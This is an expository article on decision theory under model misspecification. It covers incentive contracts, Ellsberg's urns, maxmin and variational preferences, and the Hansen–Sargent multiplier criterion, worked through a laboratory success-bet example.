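# Decision-Making under Model Misspecification: Trusted Weights, Distrusted Models and the Design of Incentives

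## Background: a principal, an agent and a set of doubtful models

Decision-making under model misspecification is the branch of decision theory that studies how people act on probability models they do not fully believe. For example, suppose the head of a materials laboratory asks a senior scientist to look for a new compound. She gives him several forecasts of how the experiments may turn out and a weight for each, the probability she assigns to that forecast being the right one. The weights come from the laboratory's long record of telling one kind of project from another, and the scientist accepts them. But he doubts the forecasts, because nobody has made this compound before and each forecast simplifies the chemistry. He suspects that every one of them is wrong in a way he cannot specify. *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts* (Mudekereza, 2026) develops a theory of incentive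 contracts for agents in this scientist's position.

If every forecast is wrong, it is not obvious what the weights are probabilities of. One interpretation is that they are the probabilities that a project is of each kind. For example, the scientist agrees that the new project is equally likely to be hard or easy, and doubts only the success rate that the laboratory predicts for each kind.

### Models, weights and the mean model

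An outcome is whatever the parties eventually observe, here success or failure. A probability model gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Utility is a number, counted in utils, that measures how much a person values what he gets in each outcome. To find the expected utility of an option under a model q, multiply the utility of each outcome y by its probability and add up:

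E_q[u] = Σ_y q(y) u(y)

Leonard Savage gave this rule its standard justification in 1954. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) restates his result that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under one probability distribution, and that the choices uniquely determine that distribution.

The laboratory head has more to offer than one distribution. She has a set Q of forecasts, each of them a probability model q. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call such models "structured", meaning that someone has put them forward for a substantive reason. An "unstructured" model, written p, is any other distribution, and it enters only as a way in which the structured ones might be wrong. She also has the weights µ, which assign a probability µ(q) to each model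 in Q. From these two ingredients anyone can compute the mean model q̄, the average of the structured models under the weights:

q̄(y) = Σ_q µ(q) q(y)

The running example is a bet that pays 1 util if a project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The chance of success is 0.2 under a pessimistic structured model and 0.8 under an optimistic one, and each model has weight one half. Under the mean model, the chance is therefore ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5. The bet's expected utility under each model equals the chance of success, so the weighted average of the two expected utilities is also 0.5.

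*Classical subjective expected utility* (Cerreia Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2013) derives a two-stage version of Savage's rule for someone who knows that the true process belongs to a given class of models. The person calculates expected utility under each model, then averages the results using the weights. The agreement above arises because both stages are plain averages, so their order does not matter and the result equals expected utility under q̄. A person who follows the rule is indifferent between facing the two models at even odds and facing a single model at 0.5.

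The weights µ are a distribution over models, while the mean model q̄ is a distribution over outcomes, and many different packages share one mean model. Suppose a second laboratory head offers a single forecast of 0.5 with full weight. She has the same mean model as the first and assigns the bet the same expected utility. If the project then succeeds once, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the optimistic model in the two-model package from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of success on a second attempt rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Under the single forecast it stays at 0.5. The mean model therefore summarises the package for one decision at one moment, but it does not determine how the forecast should change with new evidence.

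The mean model is usually not a member of Q either. In the example, nobody has proposed that the chance of success is 0.5, and if it were, both structured models would be wrong.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists now commonly separate three kinds of uncertainty. Formenti takes this division from Hansen and Marinacci's *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (2016). Risk is uncertainty about the outcome when the model is given. Someone who draws a card from a deck that is half red and half black faces only risk.

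Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in Q is correct, assuming that one of them is. For an example in their survey, Gilboa and Marinacci entered the test results of an imaginary patient, John, into five online calculators of heart-disease risk in May 2010. Three gave a risk of 25, 25 and 27 per cent, and the other two gave 50 and 53 per cent. If John is sure that one of the five formulas is correct for him but cannot tell which, he faces ambiguity.

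Misspecification is the possibility that the truth lies outside Q. John faces it if he suspects that all five formulas leave out something that matters in his case. All five could be wrong even if the true risk were within the range of their answers, as 40 per cent would be.

Nobody may ever observe a true probability, so Formenti explains "right" in terms of what the decision maker expects of further evidence. Under ambiguity, the decision maker expects that with enough good evidence his beliefs would eventually settle on some member of Q, but under misspecification he does not commit himself to that.

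Experimental evidence suggests that people treat the three differently. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023) had 125 students at Bocconi University value bets on the colour of a card, with €20 at stake. For one deck, the students knew that there were two possible compositions, each with probability one half. For another, they knew the two compositions but not the odds between them, which adds ambiguity. For a third, they knew only that the deck had at least a 50 per cent chance of having one of the two compositions and might have some other, which adds possible misspecification. On average, the students would give up 8.4 per cent of the expected payoff to avoid the ambiguity and a further 5.3 per cent to avoid the misspecification. Follow-up experiments with risk professionals and an online sample supported the distinction. The doubt about the third deck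 was fairly mild, though, because the students knew a minimum probability that one of the listed compositions was correct, which the scientist in the laboratory does not know.

### How far apart are two models?

A person who thinks a model is wrong will seldom think that it might be wrong by any amount whatever. If a forecast puts success at 0.8, a true rate of 0.7 is easier to credit than a true rate of 0.1. To use this idea one needs a measure of how far an alternative p departs from a model q, and the measure that dominates the literature is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

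KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

The logarithm is the natural one. Take the optimistic model, with success at 0.8 and failure at 0.2, and an alternative that puts success at 0.7. Then

KL = 0.7 log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) ≈ −0.0935 + 0.1216 ≈ 0.028

For an alternative with a success probability of 0.5, the same sum gives −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223. This alternative is three times as far from 0.8 as the first in probability, but its relative entropy is about eight times as large, so relative entropy rises more than proportionally with the size of the error.

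If p is the truth, KL(p‖q) is the average amount by which each new observation raises the log likelihood ratio in favour of p over q. With a true rate of 0.5, ten trials give an expected total of 2.23, which corresponds to odds of roughly nine to one against the optimistic model. With a true rate of 0.7, the expected total is 0.28, or odds of about 1.3 to one, and hardly anyone would notice the error. A mistake with low relative entropy could therefore survive a fair amount of checking. Hansen and Sargent (2024), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, use relative entropy as one of a larger family of divergences, and they value its link to statistical testing because it helps to judge how much doubt is reasonable.

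Relative entropy is zero only when the two models coincide. It is infinite when an outcome has positive probability under p but zero probability under q. It also depends on the order of the models, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping 0.5 and 0.8, for example, changes it from 0.223 to 0.193.

The degree of distrust, λ, measures how much protection a person wants against errors in a model. He imagines an adversary who may replace q with p at a penalty of (1/λ)KL(p‖q) utils. A larger λ lowers the penalty for a given distortion and so expresses more distrust. In the example, λ = 2.

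| Object | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Structured models | Q | success at 0.2; success at 0.8 |
| Weights on the models | µ | ½ and ½ |
| Mean model | q̄ | success at 0.5 |
| Unstructured model | p | any other chance of success, such as 0.7 |
| Degree of distrust | λ | 2 |
| Expected utility of the bet | | 0.5 |

### The hidden-action problem

The laboratory head also cannot see how hard the scientist works, a problem that would exist even if everyone believed the forecasts. In contract theory, she is the principal, he is the agent, and the problem is called hidden action or moral hazard. The agent chooses an action a, whose effort lowers his utility by c(a) and which changes the probabilities of the outcomes y. The principal observes only the outcome, so the wage w(y) can depend only on y.

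A contract that induces the agent to take the intended action a* must satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires that taking a* leaves the agent at least as well off as leaving, which is worth U₀ to him. The incentive constraint requires that a* is at least as good for him as any other available action. These constraints conflict when the agent is risk-averse. If the principal could observe the action and were risk-neutral, she would pay a flat wage and bear all the risk. But an agent who receives a flat wage and cannot be observed chooses the action he finds least burdensome.

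The standard treatment is that of Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*. Earlier work had replaced the incentive constraint by a first-order condition, a shortcut that James Mirrlees had shown to be invalid in general. Grossman and Hart split the problem in two. For each action they find the cheapest contract that induces it, and only then do they ask which action is worth its price. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, explains the device that makes the first step tractable. Let the principal choose the utility x(y) = u(w(y)) that the agent receives in each outcome, in place of the wage itself, and write h(x) for the wage that delivers x utils. Her problem is then to minimise the expected wage bill

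Σ_y q̄_a*(y) h(x(y))

subject to

participation: Σ_y q̄_a*(y) x(y) − c(a*) ≥ U₀

incentives: Σ_y q̄_a*(y) x(y) − c(a*) ≥ Σ_y q̄_a(y) x(y) − c(a) for every other action a

Here q̄_a is the mean model under action a. Both constraints are linear in x and the wage bill is convex, so standard methods solve the problem. At the solution the agent gets exactly his outside option. Unless a* is the least costly action, he is also indifferent between a* and at least one alternative.

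The bet in the standing example can be the solution to such a problem. Suppose serious work on the project lowers the scientist's utility by 0.25 utils and leads to success with probability 0.5 under the mean model. If he coasts, he loses no utility and the project succeeds with probability 0.25, which nobody disputes. His outside option is worth 0.25 utils. Write x₁ for his utility after success and x₀ for his utility after failure, both before subtracting the effort. The incentive constraint is (0.5 − 0.25)(x₁ − x₀) ≥ 0.25, so success must bring him at least 1 util more than failure. The participation constraint is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₀ ≥ 0.5. The cheapest contract meets both exactly, with x₁ = 1 and x₀ = 0.

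If the agent's utility is the logarithm of his wage, the two payments are about 2.72 and 1, and the expected wage bill is 1.86. If the principal could observe his effort, she would pay a flat wage of 1.65, so hidden action costs her 0.21.

Contracts of this kind depend closely on the probabilities of the outcomes, because the principal pays more for outcomes that are relatively more likely under the intended action. In Stole's example, hard work produces low, middling and high output with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, while slack work produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The best contract pays least for middling output because it is the strongest evidence of slack work, but a principal would need considerable confidence in the six probabilities to design such a contract.

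### Which parts may the agent doubt?

In the Grossman–Hart problem, the pair (µ, Q) matters only through q̄. The scientist gets the same contract whether his employer shows him two equally weighted forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 or a single forecast of 0.5. Mudekereza recovers this baseline in the limit as λ goes to zero, where the agent trusts everything he is told.

If the agent has doubts, it matters what he doubts. He may believe that one of the two success rates is right but doubt the even odds between them, accept the even odds but doubt each rate, as the scientist does, or doubt both the odds and the rates. He may instead use only the mean model, with its success rate of 0.5, and doubt that. Hansen and Sargent insist on separating doubts about the weights from doubts about the models, and they treat doubt about the mean model as another approach. The principal may also doubt her own forecasts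 or what the agent can do.

The remaining questions are which parts of (µ, Q) a person may doubt and how that doubt affects choices and contracts. For the bet, we need to know how far its value falls below 0.5 under each kind of doubt. For the contract, we need to know whether any pay scale can still induce the work, what that pay scale costs, and whether the principal does better by showing the agent one forecast or two.

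## Multiple priors: trusting a set of probabilities

Someone who trusts a list of models but not the weights on them can keep the list and discard the weights. The theory of multiple priors describes decisions made this way. A prior is a probability held before seeing the evidence. The theory grew out of a puzzle about coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn has the colour named in the bet, and nothing otherwise. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from Urn II.

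Let r be the probability of drawing red from Urn I. Someone who prefers to bet on red from Urn II must think r is below 0.5. If they also prefer to bet on black from Urn II, they must think 1 − r is below 0.5, which means r is above 0.5. No value of r fits both choices.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but they prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first choice requires P(red) > P(black), but the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). The two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays, and within each pair it pays the same on both bets. The choices therefore violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between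 them.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He asked people about hypothetical bets and gave them time to reconsider. Some, such as Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Many others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms and stood by those choices. Many people would still bet on red from Urn II if it held only 49 red balls, so the preference is more than a way of breaking ties.

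### The maxmin axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, suggest that a person facing Urn I has too little information to form one prior. He considers a set C of them and values each option f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min_{p∈C} E_p[u(f)]

Suppose the set for Urn I contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6. If the prize is worth 1 util, a bet on either colour is worth 0.4 utils with Urn I and 0.5 with Urn II.

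Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this maxmin criterion from axioms about preferences. An option gives the person a lottery with known odds in each state of the world, such as each colour of ball, so he can mix two options by tossing a coin between them. Four of the axioms are conventional and require that the ranking is complete and transitive, that it has no sudden jumps, that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and that the person is not indifferent between all options.

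The fifth axiom is certainty-independence. If someone prefers f to g, he must also prefer a mixture of f and h to a mixture of g and h in the same proportions, whenever h is an option that gives the same lottery in every state. The standard independence axiom of expected utility requires this for every h, including those whose lottery varies by state.

Suppose that a person is indifferent between f, a bet on red from Urn I, and g, a bet on black from the same urn. If he tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to take, he has an even chance of the prize whatever ball comes out, just as he would with Urn II. Under standard independence, he must remain indifferent when both f and g are mixed half and half with g. The mixture of f and g would then be exactly as good as g alone, so he could not prefer a bet on Urn II to g. Certainty-independence allows that preference because g is not constant.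 Ellsberg ruled out the coin-toss hedge by never letting people choose both the colour and the urn.

Under the sixth axiom, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options considers any mixture of them at least as good as either one.

### Why the axioms lead to a minimum

The proof starts with options that give the same lottery in every state. The axioms reduce to those of ordinary expected utility for these options, and this gives the utility function u. Every other option is as good as some sure amount of utility. In the standing example, x is a pair of payoffs in utils, one after success and one after failure, and I(x) is the sure amount the person finds equally good.

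Certainty-independence implies that adding a sure k utils to both payoffs raises I(x) by k, and that doubling both payoffs doubles I(x). Uncertainty aversion then implies that I(x + z) ≥ I(x) + I(z). If x and z have equal value, their half-and-half mixture is worth at least as much as either, and doubling the mixture gives the inequality. If their values differ, adding a sure amount to the worse option makes them equal, so the same argument applies, and the added amount cancels from both sides.

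A function with these properties is concave, so for any option x there is a linear function that equals I at x and is nowhere below it. Because more utility is never worse and a sure util is worth exactly one util, the coefficients of that linear function are non-negative and add up to one, so they are probabilities. Repeating this for every option gives a set of probability distributions. Each of them gives x an expected utility of at least I(x), and one gives exactly I(x), so I(x) is the minimum expected utility of x over the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler also show that the person's choices determine the set uniquely, provided it includes all mixtures of its members and its boundary.

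If a person's set of probabilities for success runs from 0.2 to 0.8, a bet that pays 1 util on success is worth 0.2 to them, and so is a bet that pays 1 util on failure. Holding both bets is worth 1, because together they pay 1 util for certain. With a single probability, the values of the separate bets would also add up to 1.

### What a maxmin decision maker trusts

The laboratory's two models assign success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Including their mixtures adds every probability in between but does not change the minimum, so the bet on success is worth 0.2. The table compares this value with expected utility as the package of models and weights changes.

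| Models (chance of success) | Weights | Expected utility | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | ½, ½ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | ⅓ each | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | ⅓ each | 0.367 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Changing the weights has no effect on the maxmin value, but adding or removing a model can change it a lot. The worst case can be any probability in the set, with no penalty, and probabilities outside the set are ignored. The value of the bet is therefore determined by a success rate of 0.2, the lowest in the set, while a rate of 0.19 is ignored just as completely as a rate of zero.

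If the set of probabilities is the list of structured models, the maxmin decision maker fears ambiguity but not misspecification. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* describes him as neutral towards misspecification and traces this neutrality to certainty-independence.

He also does not believe the worst. The least favourable model for a bet on failure is the optimistic one, so no single pessimistic forecast could explain both valuations. Ellsberg similarly said that cautious people act as though the bad cases were more likely than their best estimates imply, without expecting them to happen.

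### Two readings of the set

Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two interpretations of C. The first extends Savage's subjective theory by replacing his single prior with a set. An observer infers the set from a person's choices, just as he would infer a single prior, and it need not match any list of forecasts the person has seen. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* points out that the axioms do not formally link C to the available probabilistic information.

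The second interpretation goes back to Abraham Wald, who in 1950 treated statistical problems in which the possible distributions are given in advance. Wald thought it generally reasonable to guard against the worst of them when no prior distribution over them exists or the experimenter does not know it. In this Waldean interpretation, the set of probabilities is the list Q, which is part of the problem's description and would be the same for every decision maker.

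The two readings interpret the same choices differently. The subjective set reflects both what a person knows and how cautious he is, while the Waldean set contains only what he knows. Suppose that a scientist values a bet on success and a bet on failure at 0.4 each. On the subjective reading, his set runs from 0.4 to 0.6, but this doesn't reveal which forecasts he has seen. He may have seen forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 and valued each bet using the worse one, or he may have seen 0.2 and 0.8 and discounted both extremes. On the Waldean reading, a person who has seen 0.2 and 0.8 and follows the criterion must value both bets at 0.2.

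### Giving one probability a privileged place

Ellsberg had already considered choosing by the worst case alone and found it wasteful. It would ignore all the evidence about which of the reasonable distributions is more likely. He proposed that a person should form a best estimate, decide how much confidence ρ to place in it, and score each option by

ρ × (expected utility under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility over the reasonable set)

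For the urn with three colours, he set the utility of the prize at 6, the best estimate at one third for each colour and ρ at ¼. The bet on red then scores 2 and the bet on black 0.5, while "black or yellow" scores 4 and "red or yellow" 2.5. These scores reproduce the usual choices. If a sample from the urn raises ρ to ¾, the score for black rises to 1.5, which narrows its gap with red.

Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that this counts the bad cases twice, because the best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. He answered that the best estimate expresses only a person's judgement of how likely the events are relative to each other, and that the person separately judges how far he can rely on all his information taken together.

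Ellsberg's rule is itself a case of maxmin with a smaller set. Take a reference probability q̄ and mix it with each member p of a wider set P, giving weight 1 − ε to q̄ and ε to p. The lowest expected utility over these mixtures is

(1 − ε) E_q̄[u] + ε min_{p∈P} E_p[u]

which is Ellsberg's score with ρ = 1 − ε. Economists and statisticians call this ε-contamination. For the bet, let the reference be the mean model at 0.5, let P run from 0.2 to 0.8, and let ε be 0.2. The set shrinks to the interval from 0.44 to 0.56, and the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44.

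With these numbers, ε-contamination has the same effect as limited doubt about the weights. Hansen and Sargent write maxmin as a minimum over alternative weights and leave the models unchanged. If the weight on the optimistic model can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of success again ranges from 0.44 to 0.56. The original weights now matter because they determine the centre of the interval. Changing them to 0.7 on the optimistic model and 0.3 on the pessimistic one raises the mean model to 0.62 and the ε-contamination value to 0.536.

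If instead P contains every possible distribution, the worst case is certain failure and the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The structured models then matter only through their mean, as they do under expected utility.

In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) model a decision maker who ranks pairs (P, f), where f is an option and P is the available information, given as a set of probabilities he has been told contains the true one. He can therefore compare the same bet under different information, such as a bet on black from an urn whose composition he knows and from one whose composition he does not. Under axioms close to those of Gilboa and Schmeidler, he applies maxmin to a second set of probabilities, φ(P), which depends on that information.

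Two further axioms relate φ(P) to P. Under the first, if the information is one precise probability, the person uses that probability. Under the second, if one option is better than another under every member of P, he ranks it higher under P as a whole. Together these conditions imply that φ(P) lies inside P. With additional assumptions of symmetry and consistency, φ(P) is P shrunk towards its Steiner point, a geometrical average that serves as its centre. The degree of shrinkage measures the person's attitude to imprecision. The result is ε-contamination with the centre of P as the reference. He maximises expected utility at ε = 0 and considers the whole of P at ε = 1.

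Gajdos and colleagues can thus separate the information, described by the set P, from the person's dislike of imprecision, measured by ε. The subjective reading combines the two. A researcher can compare ε across people even if their attitudes to risk differ. The approach also shows why people do not always prefer a smaller set. Someone with ε = 0.2 values the bet at 0.44 when he knows only that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 when he learns that it is exactly 0.2. An earlier model by Wang requires people always to prefer the smaller set. In that model, nobody can value the bet more under the wide interval than when the chance is known to be 0.2, which is why the model leads to maxmin over the entire set.

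For the laboratory, however, the Steiner point cannot replace the weights. The centre of the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 is 0.5 whether the employer's records support the optimistic model or the pessimistic one. To use the records, the scientist's information must include a reference probability as well as a set, and Wang's model includes such an "anchor".

### Leaving some options unranked

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops the assumption that a person can compare every pair of options. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Because the probabilities can disagree, Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under all of them.

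Bewley's decision maker cannot rank the bet on success against a sure 0.4 utils, because the bet is worse under the pessimistic model and better under the optimistic one. He keeps whichever he already holds. He would exchange a sure amount for the bet only if the amount were below 0.2, and would give up the bet only for more than 0.8. A maxmin decision maker would choose the sure 0.4 whichever he started with.

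Maxmin can also be seen as a different way of filling the gaps in Bewley's ranking. When the models disagree about whether an uncertain option is better than a sure amount, the maxmin decision maker takes the sure amount, whereas Bewley's keeps what he already has. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* adopts this condition, called caution, from earlier work. It requires a person to choose the sure amount unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every model. The bet is at least as good as a sure 0.2 utils under every model, but not as good as any larger amount, so its value is exactly 0.2, its minimum expected utility.

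Ellsberg noticed that his own rule also favours the status quo, but for a different reason. People often know the odds of a familiar activity fairly well, even when it is risky, while the odds of an innovation are ambiguous, so his decision maker would tend to prefer the familiar activity. If the odds of both were equally ambiguous, this reason would disappear, but Bewley's inertia would remain. Inertia doesn't help a scientist choose between two new projects when she has no current one to keep.

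### Is maxmin too cautious?

Suppose a person considers every composition of Urn I possible, including one with no red balls, and applies maxmin to all of them. He then values a bet on red at zero. He would therefore rather bet on red from an urn known to contain one red ball and 99 black ones, a preference few people would share.

Gajdos and colleagues reply that this extreme pessimism comes from assuming that the set contains every probability compatible with the information. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not require this, since the information is not part of their model. A person who values the bet on red at 0.4 reveals a set whose lowest probability of red is 0.4, and the criterion describes him accurately.

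How cautious he is depends on how the set is chosen. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, argues that some standard uses of classical statistics fit this approach, with confidence regions as the sets. If 100 comparable projects have produced 50 successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60 and the bet is worth 0.40. A 99 per cent interval lowers the value to 0.37, while 400 projects with the same success rate raise it to 0.45 at the 95 per cent level. More evidence reduces caution, as it should, but the confidence level is set by convention. The set can also contain all models within a fixed relative entropy of a reference model or, where evidence arrives in stages, be "rectangular", which keeps later choices consistent with earlier plans.

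The reply is convincing on the subjective reading, though it makes the theory less useful as advice. Someone who asks how cautious to be learns only that he should choose his set and then prepare for the worst probability in it. The reply does not work on the Waldean reading, because the list of models is given and the decision maker cannot remove models to suit his temperament.

Trimming the list would not help the scientist much in any case. Suppose the pessimistic model has a weight of only 0.01, based on the laboratory's records. If he keeps that model on the list, he takes a sure 0.21 utils over the bet, although the bet's expected utility is 0.794. If he removes the model, he values the bet at 0.8 and takes no precaution against a low success rate. He accepts the weight, but maxmin over the list gives him no way to use it.

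## Penalised distortions: variational and multiplier preferences

Maxmin draws a sharp line between the probabilities in the set and all others, whereas doubt about a forecast usually comes in degrees. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, allow for this by admitting every probability distribution and attaching a penalty to each. The value of an option f is

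V(f) = min_p { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

The imagined adversary may choose any distribution p, but choosing p adds c(p) utils to the person's expected utility. Preferences of this form are called variational. The utility function u describes the person's attitude to risk, and the index c describes his attitude to not knowing the probabilities.

### The penalty

The index c must satisfy three conditions. Its lowest value is zero, so a guaranteed level of utility is valued at exactly that level. It is convex, so the penalty on a mixture of two distributions is never more than the average of their penalties, weighted as in the mixture. It is also lower semicontinuous, so the penalty cannot jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of distributions.

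These conditions allow several familiar decision rules as special cases. If c is zero on a closed, convex set of probabilities and infinite elsewhere, the adversary can choose any probability in the set without penalty but none outside it, which gives maxmin. If the set contains only the mean model q̄, the result is expected utility. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2008; journal version 2011) lists the mean-variance rule of portfolio theory as another special case, in which the penalty grows with the squared deviations of p/q from 1.

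A lower c means more aversion to uncertainty, because the adversary can do the same damage at a smaller penalty. If two people share the same u and the first has the lower penalty for every p, the first never values an option more than the second does. So whenever the first takes an uncertain option over a sure amount, the second does too. An expected-utility maximiser who believes q̄ is the limiting case, with an infinite penalty on every other p. Anyone whose penalty for q̄ is zero is at least as cautious as that person, and values the bet on success at 0.5 or less.

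Choices do not always determine c completely. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 util, the adversary never chooses a distortion with a penalty of 2 utils, so raising that penalty to 3 does not affect the person's choices. Cerreia Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2015), in *The structure of variational preferences*, show that there is a smallest and a largest index c among those that represent the same preference. They interpret the smallest as the person's attitude to uncertainty and the largest as the uncertainty the person perceives. When utility is unbounded, there is only one index.

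### A weaker independence axiom

Suppose that someone values the bet on success at 0.28 utils when the prize is 1 util and at 0.19 utils when it is half a util. He prefers a sure 0.3 utils to the full bet, but he prefers the half-sized bet to a sure 0.15 utils. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 50% chance of getting nothing added to each option. His preferences therefore violate certainty-independence, which requires that mixing both options with the same sure thing not change their ranking.

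Maccheroni and colleagues replace maxmin's certainty-independence axiom with weak certainty-independence and keep the other axioms. If a person prefers one mixture to another when tails brings nothing, he must still prefer it when tails brings a sure 10 utils, as long as the chance of tails stays the same. Unlike certainty-independence, the weaker axiom allows the preference to reverse when that chance changes.

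Under the weaker axiom, adding k utils to every payoff still raises the sure equivalent I(x) by k, but doubling every payoff need no longer double it. Together with uncertainty aversion, the property that survives still makes I concave, so for each option x there is a linear function plus a constant that touches I at x and is nowhere below it. As before, the coefficients of the linear part are probabilities. For a given p, the smallest constant that keeps the function above I everywhere is

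c(p) = sup_x { I(x) − E_p[x] }

and I(x) is then the minimum over p of E_p[x] + c(p). The penalty for p is therefore the most by which this person's valuation of any option can exceed that of an expected-utility maximiser who believes p.

If the doubling property also held, scaling up an option's payoffs would increase any positive gap I(x) − E_p[x] without limit. Every penalty would then be zero or infinite, which gives maxmin again. Ball (2023), in *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations*, proves the full theorem using only one result from functional analysis, the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that the supporting linear functions exist.

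The remaining property is open to question because it implies that a person who receives an extra 100 utils whatever happens is exactly as wary of an uncertain project as before. Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, axiomatises a wider class in which people become more willing to bear uncertainty as they grow richer. Variational preferences are the special case in which wariness does not change with wealth.

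### The multiplier criterion

To use the theory, one has to choose c. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, had already proposed the penalty that most applied work now uses. They borrowed it from control theory, where engineers design rules for systems whose equations they know to be approximations. The decision maker has one reference model q, and the penalty is (1/λ)KL(p‖q). This is the multiplier criterion:

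V(x) = min_p { E_p[x] + (1/λ) KL(p‖q) }

Here x(y) is the payoff in utils after outcome y. The minimisation has an explicit solution. Write κ for the Lagrange multiplier on the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating with respect to p(y) gives

x(y) + (1/λ)(log[p(y)/q(y)] + 1) + κ = 0

so log[p(y)/q(y)] equals −λx(y) plus a constant that is the same for every outcome. Choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one gives

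p*(y) = q(y) exp(−λx(y)) / E_q[exp(−λx)]

The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that falls exponentially with its payoff, an operation known as exponential tilting. Because the objective is convex in p, this solution is the minimum. Taking logarithms gives log(p*/q) = −λx − log E_q[exp(−λx)], so the penalty at the solution is −E_p*[x] − (1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λx)]. The expected payoff cancels, leaving

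V(x) = −(1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λx)]

With the mean model as the reference, success has probability 0.5. If λ = 2, the expectation is 0.5 × e⁻² + 0.5 = 0.568, and the bet is worth 0.283. The next table shows what the adversary could achieve with other distortions.

| Distorted chance of success | Expected utility | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.041 | 0.341 |
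| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.096 | 0.296 |
| 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.163 | 0.283 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.247 | 0.297 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

He stops at about 0.12, because pushing the chance lower would raise the penalty by more than it lowered the expected utility. With λ = 0.5 the bet is worth 0.438, and with λ = 10 only 0.069. As λ falls to zero the value approaches expected utility, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the lowest payoff that has positive probability under q. The value also depends on the shape of the penalty. With the mean-variance penalty, scaled so that the value is the expected payoff minus λ/2 times the payoff's variance, the bet is worth 0.25 at λ = 2.

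Setting λ = 2 means guarding against a true rate of 0.12 rather than 0.5. If the true rate were 0.12, ten trials would yield expected odds of about 27 to one against 0.5. This much distrust would be excessive for a process with a long record, because so large an error would have shown up in the data, but less so for a compound that nobody has made.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, give three interpretations of the same behaviour. The person may fear a malevolent opponent, be unusually averse to risk, or hold slanted beliefs. But the slant depends on which bet he is considering. He acts as if the success rate were 0.12 for a bet on success and 0.88 for a bet on failure.

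He still trusts the reference model about which outcomes are impossible, because the penalty is infinite for any p that allows one of them. The reference here is the mean model, so he values the bet at 0.283 whether his employer shows him forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 or a single forecast of 0.5.

### A penalty or a hard limit

One could instead let the adversary choose any distribution p with KL(p‖q) ≤ η, without penalty, and none outside this ball. This is again maxmin, but over a set built around the reference model q.

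The two problems are linked by a Lagrange multiplier. Let K(η) be the lowest expected utility in a ball of size η. The adversary who pays a penalty can be thought of as choosing the size of the ball first, at a price of 1/λ per unit of entropy:

V = min_η { K(η) + η/λ }

In the example he chooses η = 0.328. The worst success rate in that ball is 0.119, and adding the penalty of 0.164 gives 0.283. Hansen and colleagues prove a version of this link for whole decision problems. Under their conditions, a plan that is best for someone with a given λ is also best for someone with a suitable η, so an observer could not tell from one chosen plan whether the person had λ or η in mind.

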